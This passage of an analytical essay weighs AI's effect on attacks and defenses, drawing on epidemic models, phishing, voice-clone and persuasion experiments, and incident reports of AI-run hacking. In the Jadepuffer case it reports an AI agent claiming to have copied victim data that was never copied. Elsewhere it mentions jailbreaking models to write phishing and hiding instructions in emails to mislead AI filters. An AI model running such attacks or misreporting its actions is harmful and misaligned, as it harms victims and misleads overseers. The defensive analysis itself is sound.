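Defenders can also spread their costs across many organizations. Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an organization under attack can have someone else defend it. Small organizations can't afford large teams or the best specialists, but they can buy protection from a private company that serves many clients. If such a company spends $1 million to develop a defense and has 10,000 clients, each client's share is $100. Mass attackers benefit from the same economy of scale.

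But cheaper labor does not help both sides equally. Lohn lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among the defender's disadvantages. An attacker whose AI fails 19 times in 20 can move on to the next company, but a hospital can't let an AI install 20 repairs if one of them will shut down its patient records. Defenders also have to adopt the new tools, and the companies that criminals once ignored are the least likely to do so. Cheap defensive labor may therefore widen the gap between well-protected and badly protected organizations.

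### What incident reports can show

Most of the public evidence on AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic, which bans customers it catches misusing Claude. It described a series of thefts and ransom demands in *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a spying operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and several campaigns from the following months in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig also reported a ransomware attack in *JADEPUFFER* (2026). The title is Sysdig's name for the unknown operator.

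Such reports can show that a kind of attack has happened, how the work was divided, and a minimum number of victims, but not how common the attacks are. Anthropic sees only the use of Claude and reports only the misuse it detects. Criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines leave no record with any AI company. Anthropic also chose the cases in its 2026 report because they were notable, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". No one can tell how many targets the same people would have reached without AI. Both companies sell products for defenders, so they have some reason to emphasize the danger, though Anthropic also has a reason to play down harm done with its own model.

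| Campaign | What the AI did | What people did | Targets and breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, reported August 2025 | Looked for weak organizations, broke in, sorted stolen data, set ransoms and wrote the notes | One criminal set the goals and preferred methods | At least 17 organizations potentially affected within a month; attempts unknown |
| Espionage, reported November 2025 | 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work | Chose the targets and approved the main steps | About 30 targeted; "a handful" breached |
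| Political hacking, spring 2026 | Scouted targets, helped with break-ins and built a search engine for the stolen data | One person chose the targets and published the data | 42 targeted; at least 14 breached |
| Espionage linked to Russia, reported September 2026 | Ran much of the operation and replaced tools that security products had recognized | Chose the targets and adjusted the automated work | More than 20 targeted; mail taken from at least eight organizations |
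| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group, reported September 2026 | Searched for software flaws and scouted targets around the clock | Ran the program and took part in break-ins | About 50 targeted; three breaches described |
| Jadepuffer, mid-2026 | Ran the attack from break-in to ransom note | Chose the victim and set up the servers | One production database destroyed; no other victims known at the time |

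The extortion case fits the idea that skilled labor was scarce better than the $20 threshold. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 from each victim, and occasionally more. Anthropic does not say who paid, but even a single payment of $75,000 would have averaged about $4,400 across the 17 organizations, enough to pay for a good deal of human labor. AI probably mattered most because it let one person attack 17 organizations in a month. The victims included emergency services and religious institutions, but demands this large show that the criminal was not yet pursuing targets worth $20.

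The November campaign gives a rough idea of how far costs had fallen. Anthropic estimates that human operators, whom it identifies as a Chinese state-sponsored group, still did 10 to 20 percent of the work. If that share applied to the $500 attack in the example, and the AI itself cost almost nothing, each target would still take $50 to $100 of human labor. At a 5 percent success rate, the threshold would then be $1,000 to $2,000, far below $10,000 but well above $20. The operators also had to check the AI's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

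Spies do not need each break-in to make a profit, so the gain in this model has to stand for whatever they value. The same is true of the political hacker, who targeted European parties, media organizations and think tanks. The hacker ran the month-long campaign on AI access stolen from paying customers, which brought even the cost of the AI close to zero. The stolen data included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions. The hacker then published a service that let anyone look up members of a political movement by name. Although each break-in was limited, the harm was irreversible because nobody can make such information private again.

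The hacker got into a third of the 42 targets, and the November spies got into perhaps 10 to 17 percent of theirs, if "a handful" means three to five. We can't infer the success rate of a typical AI-run attack from these cases, because unsuccessful campaigns attract less attention. But they show that assuming a 5 percent success rate is not obviously too generous to the attacker.

Anthropic argues that cheaper labor "makes previously marginal targets viable". Its cases support the claim only indirectly, since none compares the size or wealth of victims before and after attackers adopted AI. They are better evidence of campaigns against many targets at once. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Other criminals, linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters, broke into a software provider and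 took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Locality was low because the customers all depended on the same supplier, and they could have lost the data even if their own systems were perfectly secure.

Anthropic reports that in these operations people still usually chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. According to Herley, the difficulty of finding suitable targets and turning access into money limits criminals even when breaking in is easy. A human directed every step of several of the most serious breaches. Greater AI autonomy lets an attacker reach more targets for less money, but it does not by itself make each breach worse.

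The operations also didn't depend on any kind of attack that was new to defenders, so ordinary precautions, such as prompt updates and careful handling of passwords, can still lower the attackers' success rate. But these precautions now have to work at many more organizations.

### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a less dramatic picture from a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users wanted help with preparation, and 69 percent used Claude to develop tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

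Writing a malicious program is a one-time expense that a criminal can spread over every later victim. Cheaper preparation lets more people start attacking but barely changes the cost of adding one more target. AI that works inside the victim's network does lower that cost. At least in this sample, most attackers were not yet saving the labor that had made less valuable targets unprofitable to attack.

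They may have been moving in that direction. Guru and colleagues scored each account by the attacker's apparent threat, how much Claude contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Improved detection may account for some of the increase. The sample also includes only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and a case could score high without the attack succeeding. The study does not count how many organizations the 832 users breached, so it gives no success rate for the model.

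### Jadepuffer

In the Jadepuffer case, an AI agent ran a ransomware attack from the break-in to the ransom note with little human involvement. When one step failed, it found and applied a fix in 31 seconds. A person still chose the victim and set up the servers, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* (2026). The agent also had a working password for the victim's database that it had not found during the attack, so someone may have done part of the work earlier.

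The attack was destructive but seems to have been a poor way to make money. The agent encrypted the victim's data without saving the key, so not even the attacker could have restored it. It also claimed to have copied the data elsewhere first, but Clark found no evidence of that. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a well-known example from technical documentation, and the AI may have reproduced it. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the operator was unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The security firm NCC Group thinks the attack may have been a proof of concept (Campus Technology, 2026, *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help*).

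Under Herley's profit condition, criminals would not carry out an attack that brings in nothing, at least once they realized it. But Clark estimates that running such an agent on stolen AI access costs close to nothing, so incompetent criminals can afford to try, and their victims lose the data anyway. Lower costs may therefore produce more attacks in which paying the ransom does not help. Keeping a separate copy of the data and repairing known flaws protect against both competent and incompetent attackers. More than a year before Jadepuffer's attack, the US cybersecurity agency had listed the flaw that let it in as one that attackers were using.

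Seventeen days later, Jadepuffer returned to the server through which it had first broken in, this time with ransomware meant to destroy AI models. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports Sysdig's estimate that rebuilding a model would cost $75,000 to $500,000. The ransomware could not steal data, so a victim with a recent copy of its model would have had little reason to pay. A copy several months old would help much less, because the owner would have to repeat all the training done since.

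Clark's description of planted text and captured files suggests that this server was a decoy that Sysdig was watching. If so, the second attack may have destroyed nothing of value. Herley had proposed fake targets to waste criminals' time, since each one makes real victims harder to find. A decoy deters attackers if it wastes $500 of labor, but not if it wastes only $1. Decoys remain useful because they give defenders an early look at the attack. AI may make that look more informative, since Jadepuffer's agent wrote its reasons for each step in plain language as it worked.

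## Models of self-spreading harm: when protecting each target stops an outbreak

Jadepuffer's operator destroyed one database in one attack, and would have had to start again to hit a second company. Someone who releases a computer worm or an airborne virus has to launch only the first attack, because each victim then infects others. Herley's profit condition, which compares the gain from each target with the cost of trying it, protects nobody in that case. Precautions still help, but their effect on the number of victims has to be calculated differently.

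### From one case to many

Halving the success rate of a phone scam halves the number of victims, but halving everyone's chance of catching a virus can prevent far more than half of the infections. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. The first case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and the tenth round contains 3^10, or about 59,000 people. If a precaution halves everyone's chance of infection, each case leads to only 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round contains 1.5^10, or about 58 people. The tenth round is smaller by a factor of 1,024 because the halving repeats in every round. But each case still infects more than one other person on average, so the outbreak keeps growing, and the twentieth round contains about 3,300 people.

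The reproduction number, R, is thus 3 without the precaution and 1.5 with it. R0 is the value of R when nobody has any protection. *Herd immunity* (Ashby and Best, 2021) describes R0 as the product of three averages: contacts per day, the chance of infection per contact, and the number of days a person stays infectious. Ten contacts a day, a 6 percent chance and five days give an R0 of 3. The same virus can have a higher R0 in a crowded city than in a village because people in the city have more contacts. Ashby and Best put R0 at about 2 to 4 for Covid-19 and 12 to 18 for measles.

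### How many people must adopt a precaution

Suppose a fraction f of the population adopts a measure that cuts the chance of catching the infection by a fraction e. Of the R0 people whom a case would otherwise infect, a fraction f have the measure, and it saves a fraction e of those. That leaves

R = R0 × (1 − ef)

The outbreak dies out if R is below 1, which requires

f > (1 − 1/R0) / e

*Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) gives the same threshold for an imperfect vaccine. If e is 0.8 and R0 is 3, about 83 percent of people have to adopt the measure. If R0 is 10, the threshold is 112.5 percent, which is impossible. Even if everyone adopts the measure, a fifth of the infections still get through and R is 2. An 80 percent effective measure can't stop an outbreak with an R0 above 5 by itself, even with full adoption.

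Some measures also make an infected person less likely to infect others. If a measure cuts both risks by e, a protected person is only 1 − e times as likely to catch the infection and, once infected, passes it on only 1 − e times as much. The two factors multiply, so protected people contribute (1 − e)² times as much to the spread as unprotected people:

R = R0 × [1 − f + f(1 − e)²]

With e at 0.8, the threshold for an R0 of 3 falls from 83 to about 69 percent. For an R0 of 10 it becomes about 94 percent, which is hard to reach but possible. Weaker measures benefit even more. A measure that halves only the chance of catching the infection cannot stop an outbreak with an R0 of 3 even if everyone adopts it, but one that also halves the chance of passing it on can do so at 89 percent adoption.

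*Bidirectional impact of imperfect mask use on reproduction number of COVID-19* (Fisman, Greer and Tuite, 2020) applies this reasoning to masks. In its model, widespread use of partly effective masks could bring R from 3 to below 1 if the masks protected both wearers and the people around them. Where distancing had already lowered R to 1.5, limited use of masks that only reduced transmission from wearers could be enough to bring it below 1. Measures that are inadequate separately can therefore work in combination, though the model does not show how well masks perform in practice.

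### Who meets whom

These formulas assume random mixing, in which anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else. Suppose R0 is 3 and 90 percent of a country has perfect protection. With random mixing, R is 0.3 and an outbreak soon ends. But if the other 10 percent live in the same towns and meet mostly one another, each case among them still infects nearly three people. Fisman and colleagues found that when mask users and non-users each mix almost entirely with their own group, masks cannot bring R below 1.

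In a simulation of measles in California, *The role of vaccination coverage, individual behaviors, and the public health response* (2015) found that 80 percent coverage prevented outbreaks when unvaccinated people were least clustered, but preventing them at every level of clustering took about 95 percent. Measles outbreaks still occur in countries where more than 95 percent of people have had at least one dose, according to *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles* (2024). An attacker could start an outbreak inside a cluster of unvaccinated people, which a natural outbreak would reach only by chance.

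Uneven contact can also help defenders who can identify the targets that spread the most. Fine and colleagues imagine a high-risk group in which each case infects five others in the group, and a low-risk group in which each case infects one. Vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group alone would prevent outbreaks, at a much lower cost than vaccinating 80 percent of everyone. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated outbreaks among AI assistants and found that each assistant infected early passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, until uninfected assistants ran out and R fell below 1. Of the infected assistants, 53 percent infected no others, and the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions.

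Computer networks can be even more uneven. In "scale-free" networks, a few machines have vastly more connections than the rest. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) recounts that the contagiousness an infection needs to persist in such networks falls toward zero. Protecting machines at random does little there if it misses the few highly connected ones.

### Whether enough people will volunteer

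Each person who adopts a precaution also protects others, who then have less reason to adopt it. *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy* (Bauch, Galvani and Earn, 2003) models this for a deliberate release of smallpox. It assumes a 1 percent chance of an attack, a 30 percent death rate among those infected, and one death per million vaccinations. On these numbers, a self-interested person benefits from getting vaccinated before an attack only if their chance of catching smallpox after one exceeds about one in 3,000. Once 19 percent of people are vaccinated, the chance falls to that level and nobody else volunteers.

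Expected deaths would be lowest at 47 percent coverage and 54 percent higher at 19 percent. Across a wide range of other assumptions, the gap was smaller on average, with 48 percent volunteering when the optimum was 65 percent, which raised deaths by 22 percent. The main-case optimum is well below the 80 percent coverage that would stop smallpox at the model's R0 of 5. It is lower because the model by Bauch and colleagues includes an emergency campaign that begins two weeks after the attack and vaccinates everyone still at risk. Without such a campaign, society would need far more protection in advance.

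People do not always behave this way. Polls at the time suggested that about 60 percent of Americans would choose the vaccine. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) notes that the world eradicated smallpox despite theories that voluntary vaccination should make eradication difficult or impossible. *Herd immunity and a vaccination game* (Lim and Zhang, 2020) found that the threat of an epidemic led participants in a laboratory game to reach the threshold voluntarily. Those players faced an obvious, immediate danger, however. The incentive is weaker for a disease that people rarely see. Fine and colleagues point to measles and whooping cough, for which vaccination fell in several countries after media scares. The incentive would be weaker still for an engineered virus that nobody has released yet.

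### The race between doubling and response

Two outbreaks with the same R can spread at very different speeds. If each person with a virus infects three others five days after catching it, the number of new cases doubles about every three days. If each copy of a worm infects three other machines after five minutes, the number of new infections doubles about every three minutes. Speed doesn't change how well precautions already in place work, so the adoption threshold is the same for both. But the effect of anything defenders do after an outbreak begins depends on how fast it spreads.

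Dushoff and Park (2021) show in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention* that finding and isolating cases stops an outbreak only if it removes them faster than the outbreak grows. When cases double every three days, each day health workers have to isolate about a fifth of the infected people who are not yet isolated. When the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, defenders have to isolate a fifth of them about every three minutes.

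Twenty doublings turn one case into about a million. That takes two months at three days per doubling, or three hours and 20 minutes at ten minutes per doubling. Much of this time passes before anyone notices, since the first ten doublings produce only about a thousand cases. Even slow outbreaks can get out of control. Smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1966, and doctors recognized it only at around the 45th case. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) estimates that about nine infected people were enough to make a large outbreak almost certain. After another escape in 1978, doctors quickly isolated the first patient and the only person that patient had infected, and the outbreak ended.

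*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated defenses against a computer worm like Code-Red, which spread in 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses a second. About one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so each infected machine found a new victim roughly every 20 minutes. Blocking infected machines one at a time therefore worked only if defenders blocked each within 20 minutes. Defenders could take two hours to deploy filters that recognized the worm's code, because a single sample was enough to block every copy. Against a worm that tried addresses 100 times as fast, they would have had about two minutes.

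Machine owners cannot install repairs nearly that fast. During the Code-Red outbreak, most took 16 days. Even British businesses with a policy of updating within two weeks would be far too late.

In simulations with a two-hour response, Code-Red still reached more than 25 percent of vulnerable machines when three quarters of customer networks filtered their own traffic. It reached less than 5 percent when only the 40 largest internet providers filtered, because most traffic between other networks passes through them. These figures describe a bad run, which occurred about once in 20 simulations. A few dozen providers could thus do better than thousands of networks filtering separately, provided that nearly all the large providers took part and responded automatically.

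Even filtering by the 100 largest providers could not contain a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red. Moore and colleagues estimated that this filtering would close 99.7 percent of the paths between machines, yet in their model the worm still reached at least 18 percent of its targets. At that speed each infected machine finds about 720 vulnerable ones a day, so with 0.3 percent of paths open it can still infect about two of them. The model assumes that a worm picks addresses at random, and one that starts with a list of vulnerable machines would spread faster.

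### One release after many failures

The table uses the standard epidemic model to calculate the effect of partial adoption. It assumes an R0 of 3 and a measure that cuts a user's chance of catching the virus by 80 percent per exposure but doesn't make infected users less contagious. It also assumes that the outbreak gets going, people mix at random, and nobody changes their behavior during it.

| Share who adopt the measure | R at the start | Unprotected people who catch the virus | Protected people who catch it |
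|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody | 3 | 94% | 43% |
| 40% | 2.04 | 85% | 32% |
| 60% | 1.56 | 72% | 22% |
| 80% | 1.08 | 22% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.84 | Almost none | Almost none |

A person who takes precautions alone still has a 43 percent chance of infection, despite 80 percent protection, because of repeated exposure. If 60 percent of households adopted an equally effective call-back habit against fraud, total losses would fall by about half and each careful household would keep its full protection. The same adoption rate against the virus would still leave most unprotected people infected. At 90 percent adoption, however, the outbreak ends even for people who took no precautions, whereas call-back habits do not protect households that don't use them.

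When R is below 1, a release resembles an ordinary attack with limited harm. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (2009) gives the average size of such an outbreak as 1 / (1 − R) cases, so at 90 percent adoption each release infects about six people, and a hundred releases would infect about 600. The protection becomes fragile as R approaches 1, because the average outbreak grows from 10 cases at R = 0.9 to 100 at R = 0.99.

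Above the threshold, a release can still die out if the first few patients happen to infect nobody. Hartfield and Alizon give the chance of this as 1/R for a single first case and (1/R)^n for n separate ones. At 60 percent adoption, with R at 1.56, a single release has a 64 percent chance of dying out. The chance that ten releases all die out is only about 1 percent, and one that succeeds infects 72 percent of the unprotected population. Earlier failed releases don't reduce that share, because they leave almost everyone as susceptible as before.

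An outbreak is also less likely to die out by chance when an attacker starts with more cases. At 80 percent adoption, where R is 1.08, a release that infects one person has a 7 percent chance of taking off, while one that infects 20 people has a 79 percent chance. If a few patients cause most infections, as with the SARS virus in 2003, more outbreaks die out early, but those that survive grow faster.

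A failed release can help defenders if someone detects it. A cluster of six strange cases could give doctors a sample of the virus and time to develop a vaccine, and could prompt people to take precautions they had neglected. People would also react during a large outbreak, so the real toll could be lower than the table shows. They would have weeks to react if cases doubled every three days, but if a worm doubled every ten minutes, most owners would learn of it only after it had reached their machines.

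## Experiments on people: phishing, cloned voices and personalized persuasion

A person who falls for a scam does not usually pass it on, so precautions against deception can work without a minimum share of people adopting them. How much a precaution helps the person who takes it depends on how often AI-made deceptions succeed and how much the precaution lowers that rate, both of which researchers have measured in experiments.

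### Phishing emails written by AI

Phishing messages try to make people open a harmful link or give away a password. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with skilled humans by sending emails to 101 people recruited through university flyers and mailing lists. The participants expected marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. One group received ordinary spam, and another received an invitation to a research project that human experts had written. The other two groups received messages that an AI tool had tailored to each person after searching the web for information about them, with human help in one group.

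The AI working alone drew as many clicks as the experts. But each group had only about 25 members, so the true rate behind the measured 54 percent could be anywhere from about 35 to 70 percent. The experts had also sent one email to their whole group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. The AI therefore matched a good template, which is easier than matching an expert who spends an hour on each victim. Still, it had improved since *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), an earlier trial by the same team in which GPT-4's emails did much worse than those written with an expert method.

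*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on about 7,700 staff at one university. Given only an email address, the program searched the web for its owner and used open-weight models on a single graphics processor to write a personal message.

| Trial | People | Clicks on ordinary phishing | Clicks on emails by skilled humans | Clicks on emails by AI |
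|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% (56% with human help) |
| Czybik and colleagues | About 7,700 | About 4% | 24% | 10% |

The university staff clicked far less often than the volunteers, probably in part because the university had sent them training material a week before the emails began. Real victims get no such warning. However, the university had also set its spam filter to let the messages through, an advantage a criminal would not have.

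Czybik and colleagues spent about 3 cents on each personalized, AI-written email, or 30 cents per click. Writing 100 emails by hand took them nearly 12 hours. If that labor cost $30 an hour, each click on a handwritten email would cost about $15. The AI's emails were less than half as effective as the handwritten ones, but their clicks were about 50 times cheaper. After a click, the thief still has to turn access into money.

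More information about the victim did not always help the attacker. Staff with the most material about them online clicked about half as often as the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles loosely, so the emails strayed from the facts that would have made them convincing. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge simulated phishing emails. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, and the most personal also used the worker's name, duties, a coworker and a shared project. Each of the three added levels of detail raised the odds that a worker would choose to open the link by 28 percent, so the odds roughly doubled from lowest to highest, but wrong or vague details made workers suspicious.

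These workers knew that the emails were simulated, so their answers do not predict how often they would click at work. In the survey, more personalized detail made workers who would not have clicked more likely to delete the email and less likely to report it, and a security team that receives no report cannot warn everyone else.

### Training employees to notice

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. Each employee received one fake email a month for eight months. Four groups got different lessons after clicking, and a fifth saw only an error message. The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. How recently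 employees had completed a compulsory yearly course made no significant difference.

A reduction this small hardly protects an organization that a single click can endanger. If each of 100 employees has a 10 percent chance of clicking, at least one almost certainly will, and the same is true at 8.3 percent.

The subject of the email mattered much more than the training. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to reset an Outlook password, but 31 percent clicked on a message about vacation policy. An attacker can choose the more tempting subject and keep trying. After eight months, 56 percent of the employees had clicked at least once.

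Most of the staff received little training. Only those who clicked saw a lesson. More than half of the lessons lasted under 10 seconds, and less than a quarter of the people who saw one finished it. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful. Lessons that everyone finishes might work better than current ones.

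Some earlier studies found larger benefits but often had no untrained group for comparison. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that companies often train people because they have already clicked, so the trained and untrained groups differ from the start. Ho and colleagues avoided this by assigning people to groups at random. They also describe a 15-month experiment on 14,000 employees of another organization, in which trained people did slightly worse than untrained ones.

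### Recognizing a cloned voice

A father who hears his daughter's voice asking for money has to make a harder judgment than someone reading an email. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, listeners said yes about 80 percent of the time, although they seldom confused two real people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50 percent.

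Smaller studies broadly agree that listeners do poorly at recognizing synthetic voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones can sound as real as human recordings, though the researchers had removed breaths and background noise from both. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 listeners classified human and synthetic voices reading scam scripts and were right only 37.5 percent of the time. With so few listeners and only four voices, this doesn't show that people generally do worse than chance. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people performed better than chance.

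These listeners were judging strangers' voices. A father knows his daughter's voice well, and a call gives him more to listen to than the average five-second clip in Barrington's experiments. But he is also frightened and in a hurry, and none of these experiments measured the net effect of these differences.

Listeners may also be losing confidence in real voices. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected judgments from 1,768 players of an online listening game and compared them with results from the same game in 2021. Players recognized fakes about as often as in 2021 (71 percent, compared with 73 percent), but they recognized real voices only 64 percent of the time, down from 73 percent. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players recognized 61 percent of them.

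Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and someone hangs up whenever a voice sounds fake. At the accuracy of these players, that person would hang up on about 360 genuine callers in every 1,000 calls and still believe 29 percent of the clones. People are probably less suspicious in daily life than in a game where half the clips are fake, so they would hang up on fewer genuine callers but also catch fewer clones. A computer program classified 94.5 percent of the clips correctly. But if it flagged 5 percent of genuine calls as fake, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each cloned call, and such programs often do worse on voice generators they were not trained on.

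### Defenses that do not depend on noticing

A call-back rule avoids these false alarms because it applies to every urgent request for money, however genuine the voice sounds. Such requests are rare, so checking all of them takes a family only a few minutes a year. The rule works even against a perfect clone, but it fails if the father forgets it in his panic or calls a number that the scammer gave him.

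Passkeys demand even less of people, because a phone or computer stores a secret that works only with the website it was created for. Someone fooled by a fake bank page can't give the passkey away, because the device won't respond to the wrong address. A code sent by text message is weaker, since a deceived person will type it into the fake page and the thief can use it at once. Neither helps when the victim chooses to send the money, as in a scam that clones a relative's voice.

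None of these trials tested call-back rules or passkeys, so the case for both rests on how they work. Passkeys will probably be more dependable, because a call-back rule works only if people remember to follow it, and some hospital staff closed their lessons within seconds. Czybik and colleagues also consider technical limits the most reliable protection, and they recommend two-factor login and tight restrictions on what each account can open.

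Intermediaries can stop a theft after the victim has been fooled. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them clicked. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI-written emails work better on older people than ordinary phishing emails do. But one of the 12, an 85-year-old retired physician, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money to a real scam, which failed because his bank declined the payment.

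An AI assistant that screens a person's mail still has to detect the deception, but it doesn't get tired or rushed. Ordinary filters may not be enough. When Czybik and colleagues ran their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one of 3,949. In the 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues had the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 363 phishing emails, and it caught 97 percent.

If a filter this good had screened emails that fool 10 percent of readers, only about 3 employees in 1,000 would have clicked instead of 100. Any one of them could still let an intruder in, so restrictions on each account remain necessary. The model also raised no false alarms, but the researchers tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 15 percent. People would soon switch off a filter that hid that much genuine mail.

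Heiding and Lermen doubt that any filter can reliably catch phishing by reading messages, because a malicious email can be identical to an honest one. Attackers can also use the same AI models to rewrite an email until it passes, or hide instructions in it that mislead the filter. Heiding and Lermen prefer cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which works however persuasive the text is. Individuals can't set this up alone, since mail and messaging services would have to build the checks into their systems.

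### How far AI conversations shift political views

The father can check with a phone call whether his daughter has had an accident, but a voter can't check a chatbot's arguments about immigration that way. The chatbot may be trying to persuade the voter openly, with arguments that are partly true, so the defenses that work best against fraud don't apply.

In the largest trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 paid British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, the AI moved them 9.4 points toward its side compared with people who had no such conversation. Giving the AI personal data, such as the participant's initial opinion, age and party, added only 0.43 points, and no method of personalization added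 as much as one point.

Personal details matter much more in phishing, where they almost tripled the clicks in the university trial. They probably help because the email has to pass as a message from someone with a reason to write, while an open argument doesn't need a false identity. In the political trials, the most effective instruction was to give the participant a lot of facts and evidence.

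*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved people 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for cash prizes. It beat professional charity canvassers by 5.9 points. After the researchers coached the debaters and limited the AI to short messages written at human speed, the two tied. A messaging service could perhaps weaken AI persuasion by limiting the length and speed of messages without judging their content, although the AI still matched the coached debaters under those limits.

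The effects faded. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month; the researchers did not follow up the other models. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

Conversations can also change what people do. The AI persuaded participants to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior, measured with petitions.

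In the 2026 trials, people were bad at recognizing false claims. Participants who had heard more of them were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which some participants read a short warning before an AI tried to change their minds, and the warning helped protect them against persuasion. Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labels did not make messages less persuasive.

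All these conversations took place in paid surveys, and in the first of the 2026 trials the persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few people would give a stranger's chatbot that much attention without being paid. The trials therefore measure how a conversation affects people who have it, but not how many people would have one.

### Small shifts across an electorate

Manipulation of a single person is suited to decentralized defense on most of the four questions. The harm stays mostly with that person, it does not replicate itself, and a changed opinion tends to drift back. A manipulator who builds trust over weeks can take a person's savings, but the bank and the family can still intervene before the money is transferred.

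A campaign trailing by one percentage point in an election needs to persuade just over half a percent of voters to switch from its rival, because each switch narrows the gap by two votes. If a conversation in the final week switched the votes of 5 in 100 people who had it, the campaign would have to reach about 10 percent of voters. If it switched only 1 in 100, the campaign would have to reach about half. These rates are assumptions, because the trials measured agreement with policies, not votes. An AI could easily hold millions of conversations, but getting millions of people to take part would be much harder. A rival campaign with the same tools could also cancel much of the effect.

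If such a campaign succeeded, voters might return to their earlier opinions within months, but the elected government would stay for years. The losses would also be correlated, because voters who talk to the same system all move in the same direction, whereas households fall for phone scams more or less separately. Fraud victims usually find out eventually, but persuaded voters may never think anything went wrong, so society would have less chance to learn from the attack.

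Controlling the strongest AI models would not remove this danger. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a method that picked the most persuasive of several replies. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Anyone could do the same on modest equipment. But a campaign still needs a way to reach voters, and according to the 2026 paper, online platforms can require proof of identity before letting anyone contact their users. Unlike individual voters, who see only their own conversations, platforms can also see thousands of similar ones at once.

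## Laboratory and historical evidence on computer worms

Unlike a phishing email, a computer worm does not need anyone to respond to it. It enters a machine through a software flaw or a weak password, copies itself there, and uses the copy to look for more machines. Training staff does little against it, and one company's neglected computer can endanger companies that have never dealt with its owner. Worms have troubled the internet since 1988, and researchers have recently tested whether AI can build and steer one.

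### Fast worms and late repairs

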